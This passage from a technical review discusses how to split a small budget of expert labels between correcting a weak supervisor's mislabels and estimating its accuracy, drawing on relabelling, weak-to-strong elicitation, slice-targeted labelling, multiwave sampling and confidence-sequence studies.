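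Late in training on handwritten digits, their method had corrected 39% of the wrong labels and the student reached 95% accuracy, compared with 11% and 88% for random relabelling. On photographs in ten classes, the student reached 47% accuracy with their method and 43% with random relabelling. When the annotator was wrong only 10% of the time, the methods differed very little.

They also tried more structured errors, in which the annotator confuses particular pairs of digits, such as 1 and 7. These are closer to a weak supervisor's systematic mistakes, though still artificial. By the last round, accuracy was 70.1% without relabelling, 74.2% with random relabelling, 83.7% with the existing method ActiveLab and 84.9% with their method. The order of the last two is uncertain, because ActiveLab was ahead at two of the earlier checkpoints.

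Relabelling random items gained 4 points over no relabelling, which is hard to attribute to cleaner labels. If a new label from the same annotator simply replaces the old one, it is wrong just as often, so the number of errors should stay the same on average. This is a reason not to read much into small differences in this test.

When an annotator with a 30% error rate relabels items, it fixes 70% of the wrong labels and breaks 30% of the right ones. The method therefore improves the labels only if more than 30% of the items it picks are wrong. A reliable expert's gold labels break nothing, so expert relabelling is safe even in a slice where most weak labels are right. Asking a weak supervisor again doesn't help where it has a real blind spot, because it makes the same mistake every time.

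### Errors from a real weak model

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) trains on the mistakes of an actual weak model, which none of the relabelling experiments do.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong labels | Source of the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhardt and colleagues, photographs | Human answers, with disagreement exaggerated | Simulated reviewers drawn from the same answers |
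| Bernhardt and colleagues, X-rays | Software that read medical reports, plus random flips | Labels based on radiologists' reviews |
| Chen and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Other crowdworkers |
| Forhad and Shi | Artificial flips | The same simulated annotator |
| Mallen and Belrose | A small language model | Correct benchmark labels |

The weak supervisor is a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student is Llama 3 with 8 billion. The tasks are yes-or-no versions of standard language benchmarks. The student first trains on weak labels and then on a separate set of gold ones, so the gold labels act last instead of being diluted among the weak ones. Prices are notional, at one dollar for a gold label and ten cents for a weak one. (The supervisor itself learned from 8,000 correct labels, which the budgets leave out.)

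The best choice of labels depended on the budget. With a very small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because there were too few labels of any kind to train the student fully. With an intermediate budget, a mixture worked best. Weak labels produced most of the student's improvement, and once more of them stopped helping, gold labels were the better purchase. With a very large budget, buying only gold labels worked best.

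In one version, gold labels go to the items that the student, after the weak stage, gives a probability closest to 50%. This is almost the opposite of the rule that Bernhardt and colleagues use, which ranks an evenly split prediction well below a confident disagreement. The table gives each version's best accuracy within a budget, in percent, averaged over three datasets, with the standard deviation over three runs.

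| Budget | Weak share of labels, basic version | Gold items chosen at random | Gold items chosen by uncertainty | Random choice plus a two-example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70 ± 2 | 70 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
| $257 | about 90% | 77 ± 2 | 79 ± 1 | 77 ± 3 |
| $1,025 | about 30% | 82 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 84 ± 1 |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87 ± 1 | 87 ± 1 | 88 ± 1 |

Choosing items by uncertainty can only make a difference where the best plan mixes both kinds of label, as it did at $257 and $1,025. It gained 2 points at $257 and nothing at $1,025. With three runs per version, the standard error of the 2-point difference is about 1.3, so the gain may be due to chance. Adding two worked examples to the student's prompt, which uses almost no labels, gained 5 points at $65 and 2 at $1,025. A team might do better to improve its training recipe before it works on choosing items.

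Mallen and Belrose did not look at slices, and choosing items by the student's uncertainty would probably miss the kind of slice that matters most here. A student that has copied a false rule from the weak labels is confident about the items that rule covers, so those items would be chosen last. It is an open question whether spending the same gold labels on a flagged slice would gain more than 2 points, and this set-up would be a good place to test it.

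Mallen and Belrose's results with larger students suggest that a team might train on gold labels alone. On exam questions from many subjects, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate, 256 gold labels were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter student but were enough to elicit most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after fine-tuning on as few as ten correct examples, and weak labels did not help it at any budget they could test. They caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service or the model's earlier training may have made this task unusually easy for it. Still, if a strong student needs only a few hundred correct examples, a team with 500 gold labels could train on those alone. The 500 examples would have to cover the flagged slice, but the student would never see the weak supervisor's errors.

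That escape is available only when the student has already learned the answers. The benchmarks in these experiments resemble pretraining text, as Mallen and Belrose point out, but a task with few experts may not.

### Buying labels slice by slice

Another group of experiments measures how much a model improves when it gets more correctly labeled examples from slices it handles badly. None of these experiments involves wrong labels. Their results are relevant to a team that discards doubtful weak labels and relies on the gold ones, or that trains on the gold labels last.

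Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, start from the fact that extra data helps less and less. For each slice they train models on samples of different sizes and fit a curve

loss = b × n^(−a)

where n is the number of examples in the slice and a and b are specific to it. With a = 0.3, for instance, going from 200 examples to 400 cuts the loss by 19%, while adding the same 200 to 2,000 cuts it by only 3%. An optimizer then divides the budget to lower the total loss, with a penalty for slices whose loss is above average. A slice with a high loss and a flat curve gets little, since more data wouldn't help it.

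The method started with 200 pictures of each of ten types of clothing and had a budget of 6,000 more. It spent 71% of the budget on three types, and the loss fell from 0.423 to 0.302. In a separate comparison with a budget of 3,000, the loss was 0.341, against 0.355 when each type got the same number of new pictures. The average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss fell by more, from 0.230 to 0.173. On another image dataset, the simpler rules needed 15% to 100% more data to reach the same loss. The gains are moderate overall and larger for the weak slices.

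A few hundred gold labels are too few for this method as it stands, because Tae and Whang measure the loss on 500 validation examples per slice, or 5,000 for the ten types of clothing. The idea that the worst slice isn't always the best place for new labels still applies. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a simpler order. The system tags every image with attributes such as background or lighting, lists the combinations of tags on which the model does badly, and picks new images from the worst combinations first. Chen, Zhao and Xu report better repairs than with earlier methods. The system discards combinations with fewer than 10 images, but ranking groups not much larger than that by lowest accuracy is still subject to the winner's curse.

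Tae and Whang also found that adding data for one slice can harm the others. They trained a model to recognise a person's race from a photograph, with eight slices formed from four races and two genders. Seven slices had 300 images each, and they kept adding images of white men to the eighth. The loss rose on most of the other slices but fell on white women, probably because white men and white women share the label "white" and the extra images made the model more likely to predict it. Whether fixing one slice helps another thus depends partly on whether the two have the same correct label. To account for these effects, Tae and Whang add data in stages and re-estimate the learning curves whenever the balance between slices changes much.

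Unlike training on gold labels in a separate stage, item repair avoids this side effect, because the corrected items were already in the training set.

Targeting a rare slice can still improve results on the full test set. *TALISMAN* (Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) studies object detection in driving scenes. Its training set of about 350 images contained, for example, ten motorcycles at night and a hundred in other conditions. Given three to five example images of the slice, the method searches a large unlabelled collection for images with a similar region. People label those images, and the detector is retrained on them. Average precision, a standard detection score, was about 5% to 14% higher on the rare slice than with methods that choose images by uncertainty or variety. In the experiments with motorcycles and bicycles at night, it was also 2% to 4% higher on the full test set.

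Kothawade and colleagues say the main limitation of their search is that it needs good embeddings. In a weakly labelled pool, the search could start from three to five confirmed mistakes and find more items like them for the expert to review. This would help with repairs, but the team would still need to check items at random to estimate the slice's error rate.

### Training on a lopsided set of gold labels

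If half of the gold labels come from a slice that makes up a tenth of the pool, the student may train on data that misrepresents the task. The inverse-probability weights used to correct an accuracy estimate could also correct this distortion, by making each slice label count less. But Farquhar and colleagues found that the distortion can help neural networks, in which case the weights would remove a benefit.

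Oversampling the slice can raise a model's error on the whole pool. Suppose the slice is a tenth of the pool, the correct score is 1 for every item in the slice and 0 for every other item, and the model must predict the same number for every item. Trained on a random sample, it predicts 0.1, the pool's average, and its mean squared error on the pool is 0.09. Trained on a sample that is half slice, it predicts 0.5, and the error rises to 0.25. Weighting the items by the inverse of their sampling probability brings the prediction back to 0.1. Any model too rigid to fit both groups, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, has to compromise between them, and the mix of items in the sample determines which group it fits better.

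A model flexible enough to tell the groups apart gives 1 in the slice and 0 elsewhere under either sample. Once it fits every example exactly, its training loss is zero whatever the weights, so the weights don't affect which fit is best. The make-up of the sample then mainly affects how much the model can learn about each group. If the slice's true average had to be estimated from noisy scores, using 250 examples instead of 50 would cut the variance of that estimate to a fifth. The rest of the pool would then have 250 examples instead of 450, which raises the variance there by a factor of 1.8. This trade is worthwhile when the slice is hard and the rest is easy, which is usually the case when the slice was flagged for its errors.

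Flexibility alone may not protect a model from a lopsided sample. The face-recognition models were neural networks too, and a lopsided sample still raised their loss on most slices. In practice, networks stop training before they fit everything, and they must also label new items that resemble both groups. A student whose last training stage contained only the flagged comments, 40% of them toxic, might start calling too many ordinary comments toxic. Including the gold labels from outside the slice in that stage guards against this.

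## Using one budget both to correct and to measure

A gold label bought in the flagged slice corrects more errors on average than one bought elsewhere, but an accuracy estimate also needs labels from outside the slice. A team with 500 labels can draw separate samples for correction and measurement, draw one sample for both, or buy the labels in waves and plan each wave after seeing the results of the last. The choice depends mostly on how sure the team is about the slice before it starts.

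### A separate audit sample

The simplest design splits the budget in two.

1. Fix the size of the audit sample, say 250 items, before buying any labels.
2. Draw those items at random from the whole pool and mark them as audit items.
3. Spend the other 250 labels on suspected errors, chosen by any method.
4. Estimate supervisor accuracy from the audit items alone, and correct every error found in either batch.

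In the example pool, the audit sample contains about 21 errors, and 250 random checks in the flagged slice find about 100 more, so the expert corrects about 121 labels. The standard error of the accuracy estimate is 1.76 points.

The team only has to record which items belong to the audit sample and which pool the sample came from. The targeted batch needs no sampling probabilities, so the expert can follow hunches, work down a list of suspicious items or redraw the slice halfway through. If this freedom raised the share of mislabeled items among the expert's picks from 40% to 70%, the total would rise to about 196 repairs and the accuracy estimate would be just as good.

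The accuracy estimate ignores half of the labels. A team can recover some of the lost precision by finishing the targeted batch first and then drawing the audit sample from the remaining 9,750 items. It counts the targeted items exactly, as Choi and colleagues do with a pilot, and uses the audit sample only to estimate accuracy on the rest. This lowers the standard error to about 1.64 points, but the audit can no longer help find the slice. If the team fixed the slice's boundary in advance and drew the targeted items from it at random, it can treat the slice and the rest as strata and use all the labels, which lowers the standard error to 1.34 points.

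The design fails when the two batches are pooled. A plain average over all 500 labels would put the supervisor's accuracy at about 76%. The audit is also easy to cut when money runs short, because only about one in twelve of its checks finds an error.

### One sample with a floor

In the second design, every label counts towards both correction and measurement. The team gives flagged items a high chance of selection and every other item a lower chance, but never below a set minimum. It then weights each result by the inverse of its item's chance.

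A team can set the floor from the precision it needs. If it wants a standard error of 1.5 points and expects error rates of 40% in the slice and 5% elsewhere, the variance formula for strata requires about 177 labels outside the slice, which gives each item there a 2% chance of being labeled. The other 323 labels can go to the slice, and the expert would correct about 138 labels in total. An even split would correct about 113, with a standard error of 1.28 points. But if the error rate outside the slice were actually 10%, the standard error of the first plan would be about 2 points. A program that scores items individually can set its floor by mixing in uniform draws, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do.

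The team has to record each item's selection probability when it draws the item, along with the size of the pool or of each stratum. The estimate uses every label, so the only drawback of splitting the budget is that the team corrects fewer errors. With an even split, it finds just 12 or 13 errors with the 250 labels it uses outside the slice.

An even split works best when the team has already confirmed the slice, because it loses precision if the suspected slice is a false alarm. Spreading labels evenly over many small groups can be worse. In the replay by Choi and colleagues, dividing 200 labels equally among confidence groups gave a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 points when each group's share was proportional to its size.

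Skipped items can also bias the estimate. Suppose the expert skips ten difficult items among the 250 outside the slice, and the supervisor was wrong on five of them. The measured error rate there drops from 5% to about 3.1%, which raises the overall accuracy estimate by 1.7 points. The team should log every skipped item and send it to another expert instead of replacing it with an easier one.

### Explore, confirm, correct

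A team that is unsure about its slice can buy labels in waves. Here is one plan for the example pool.

1. **Explore.** Check 100 random items, so every item has a 1% chance. About 10 fall in the suspected slice.
2. **Confirm.** Check 20 fresh items in the slice and 20 elsewhere. The slice passes if the supervisor got at least 5 of the 20 wrong.
3. **Correct.** If the slice passes, spend 220 of the remaining 360 labels there and 140 elsewhere. If it fails, spread all 360 at random over the pool.

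The difficulty is that early results decide who gets checked later, and simply pooling such labels gives a biased estimate. Discarding the exploratory labels would avoid the bias but waste a fifth of the budget. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, give weights that keep all the waves. Before starting, the team assigns each wave a share c of the final estimate, and the shares add up to 1. A natural choice is each wave's planned share of the labels, here 0.20, 0.08 and 0.72. An item that the program first picks in wave k then gets the weight

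cₖ / ((1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₖ₋₁) × pₖ)

where pⱼ is the chance the item had in wave j. The denominator is the chance of escaping every earlier wave and then being picked. These are the weights in the example if the slice passes the test.

| Where the item is | Explore | Confirm | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged slice | 20 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 36 | 46 |

The weights of the slice labels add up to about 1,000 (10 × 20 + 20 × 4 + 220 × 3.3), the size of the slice, and those of the other labels add up to 9,000. An item's weight averages exactly 1, however much the earlier results affected the later waves. Given everything that happened before wave k, the last factor, which is 1/pₖ if the program picks the item and 0 otherwise, averages 1. The same argument then removes the earlier factors one wave at a time. This holds even if the team draws the slice's boundary around errors it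 found while exploring.

This design requires more record-keeping than the others. An item's weight depends on its chances of being picked in the waves where it wasn't picked, so the team has to save every item's probability in every wave, including items that nobody ever checks. The procedure also picks each item independently, so the number of labels varies. In this plan the last wave could easily use 18 more or fewer labels than expected, so a team with a hard limit of 500 should plan to use fewer.

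The table compares the designs on the example pool. If the flag is a false alarm, the flagged items have the same 5% error rate as the rest, and each design repairs about 25 labels.

| Design | Expected repairs | Standard error, real slice | Standard error, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 audit, 250 targeted | 121 | 1.76 | 1.38 |
| One sample, half in the slice | 113 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Three waves | 113 | about 1.4 | about 1.0 |

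If the slice is real, the waves lose a little precision because the weights are more uneven. If the slice isn't real, they come close to the 0.97 of a purely random sample, because only 20 labels were used to test it.

Kluger and Bates tested their method in five experiments, using data about house prices, proteins and tree cover, and one synthetic dataset. They ran 1,000 simulations for each version and bought between 1,000 and 5,000 expensive measurements from samples of 10,000 or 20,000 items. They spent a quarter or a third of the budget on a uniform first wave, then chose items in the adaptive waves to make the estimate as precise as possible. The gain over a single uniform wave was equivalent to buying up to about 1.8 times as many labels. Moving from two waves to six helped modestly in some experiments, and moving to 26 added no noticeable gain. Their 90% intervals contained the true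 value about 90% of the time, and slightly less often when the target was a quantile.

Those experiments estimated regression coefficients and a quantile, used at least twice as many labels as the example budget, and did not count repairs. The guarantee for the intervals holds only for large samples and requires the labelling rule to stabilise as the sample grows. A pass-or-fail test meets that requirement poorly when a slice is borderline. For example, a slice with a 20% error rate would pass the test above in about a third of repeats, so the third wave could look completely different between repeats.

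At the extreme, each wave is one item, as in *Pro-Active Inference* (2026). This method draws from the items that are still unlabelled, may update its prediction model after each label, and mixes in uniform draws so that every remaining item has some chance of being picked. The sequential version in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) instead goes through the items once, in order. Kluger and Bates point out that such a program can't return to an item it passed over, even if the item later turns out to have been valuable.

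### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

If an audit reaches the precision the team needs after 150 labels, the team has 100 more to spend on repairs. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the team fixed the number of labels in advance. If it recalculates the interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%. A team that stops as soon as the interval looks convincing may stop on one of those misses.

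A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that with a stated probability all contain the true value. The team can therefore stop labeling at any point and still have a valid interval. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct them for random draws from a finite pool, which is how a team draws an audit sample. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the idea to draws with unequal probabilities, for use in financial audits.

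Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine a confidence sequence with targeted checks. Their program processes items one at a time and decides at random whether to send each to a person, giving every item at least a set minimum chance. The interval comes from a betting argument. For each candidate accuracy, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is right, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The method drops each candidate once its gambler has 20 dollars, and the remaining candidates form a 95% interval no matter when the checking stops.

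One test used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to measure how often the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot replies was better. The true agreement rate, which is the same quantity as supervisor accuracy, was about 62%. The method being tested needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide. The best rival, the robust sampling method of Li and colleagues with a betting interval added, needed about 1,100. At the same width, the tested method needed 15% fewer labels on a dataset covering the political leaning of articles and 17% fewer on one covering misinformation in headlines.

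In another simulation, three judges shared a blind spot and all responded the wrong way to a hidden factor on about 8% of the items. The intervals kept their coverage, because coverage depends on the random checks and not on the judges. The method still needed the fewest labels.

Choosing which items to check seems to have saved fewer labels than using a better interval. In the simulations, the learned checking rule saved 10.4% of the labels compared with uniform sampling, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed was much worse than uniform sampling. When both intervals used uniform sampling, the new one needed about 36% fewer labels than a standard prediction-powered interval. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which designs active queries to measure a single model's accuracy on a benchmark, also cites an analysis suggesting that uniform sampling may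 be competitive.

A confidence sequence lets a team stop labeling at any point, but it is wider than an interval calculated only once. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with a target of 2,000 labels, the final confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an interval planned for that sample size. Matching the narrower interval would take roughly 2.5 times as many labels. A team that intends to use all 500 labels should calculate an ordinary interval once, at the end.

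*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) comes closest to correcting and measuring at once. Its method predicts how a dataset's labels should change, uses those predictions to choose which records to verify, and computes a confidence sequence for a downstream score from the verified labels. It typically reached the target precision with substantially fewer checks than other methods that allow stopping at any time.

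### Accuracy after correction

Whatever the design, a team can report the accuracy of the corrected labels by adding the known repairs to its estimate:

corrected accuracy = estimated supervisor accuracy + repairs / pool size

With the even split, the expert corrects about 113 labels, which raises accuracy by 1.1 points, from an estimated 91.5% to 92.6%. The team knows this gain far more precisely than the accuracy itself because it counted the corrections. The corrections add no uncertainty, so if the 95% interval for supervisor accuracy is 91.5% plus or minus 2.5 points, the interval for the corrected labels is 92.6% plus or minus 2.5 points.

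The count is exact only if the expert is always right. Suppose the expert wrongly rejects 3% of the supervisor's correct labels and misses 10% of its mistakes. In the even split, the expert would fix about 101 labels and spoil about 12. The log would list 113 changes, but the net gain would be only about 90 correct labels.

The exact count also has to exclude changes to labels that nobody checked. In an earlier example, a corrector trained on the slice's gold labels fixed 240 of the unchecked labels and made 45 correct ones wrong. That would add nearly 2 points and bring the accuracy to about 94.6%, but the gain is an estimate based on the corrector's measured error rates. If those rates come from only 50 held-out gold labels, the small sample alone gives the gain a standard error of about 0.4 points.

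If the team instead discards the slice's unchecked labels, it has to calculate accuracy over only the items it keeps. Removing these 750 items raises accuracy to about 95.3%, but it leaves a smaller training set that is less representative, because the slice's share falls from 10% to under 3%.

### Which labels the team can use again

Correcting the weak labels and training a student on the gold ones do not change the estimate of supervisor accuracy, because the supervisor finished labelling before the expert started checking. The team can still report the estimate months later. But if the team trains the supervisor itself on the gold labels and has it relabel the pool, the estimate applies only to the supervisor before retraining.

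A retrained supervisor that has memorised its 500 gold examples gets all of them right, so scoring it on those examples gives 100% accuracy under every weighting scheme. The same is true of a student. To test either one, the team needs gold-labelled items that the model never trained on.

A separate audit sample can serve as a test set for the student if the team leaves those items out of training entirely. If the team withholds only the corrections and trains on the items with their weak labels, the student may memorise the supervisor's mistakes on them and look worse than it would on new items. Removing 250 items from a pool of 10,000 shrinks the training data by only 2.5%. With one weighted sample, the team can set aside a random half of the labelled items before training and halve each item's selection probability when computing the estimate. In the even split, this leaves 125 test labels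 in each part of the pool, and the standard error for a model with the same error rates rises from 1.28 to about 1.8 points.

Yu, Shi and Yu (2023), in *Actively Testing Your Model While It Learns*, tried moving test labels into training. Their model starts with 500 labelled images and gets 500 more in each of 20 rounds. After each round, the program picks 100 further test images, chosen to make the estimate of the model's loss as precise as possible. It then scores the current model on all the test images so far, weighting each batch according to how precise its estimate is. When no test labels were moved into training, this estimate had a lower average error than three adapted versions of existing methods in 14 of 15 comparisons.

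In the full method, 50 of the 100 test images then move from the test set to the training set. The program favours images that have a high loss, had a high chance of selection, and are unlike those the model has already trained on. The table shows the results after the last round for different shares of test labels moved. The loss is measured on 10,000 separate images, and the estimation error is the squared gap between estimated and true loss, multiplied by 1,000.

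| Share moved to training | Digits: loss | Digits: estimation error | Clothing: loss | Clothing: estimation error | Photographs: loss | Photographs: estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 3.0 | 1.55 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.54 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.51 | 5.0 | 1.53 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 0.20 | 7.6 | 0.51 | 11.1 | 1.57 | 62.2 |

Moving half of the test labels made the model slightly better and the estimate slightly worse. Moving 83% didn't improve the model any further, but made the estimation error two to nine times as large. The smaller differences may be noise, since moving 20% gave a higher loss on digits and photographs than moving none, and the estimation errors varied a lot between runs.

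Moving test items into training based on their loss is risky without careful reweighting. Suppose 100 random test items contain 9 errors, and the team moves the 50 with the highest loss into training. The remaining 50 contain no errors, so the model looks perfect. Yu, Shi and Yu reweight after each removal, and their rule hurt their estimates less than random removal did. They argue that an item with a high chance of selection is safer to remove, because the program is likely to pick similar items again.

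This trade-off applies to measuring a model that learns from the labels. It doesn't affect supervisor accuracy, because the expert's verdict on each weak label stays valid after the item enters training. For the student, a team with only 250 audit items can do something simpler than moving a few at a time: train without them, measure and report the student's accuracy, and then train a final version on everything. The final version is untested, but it differs from the tested one only in having 250 more correctly labelled examples.
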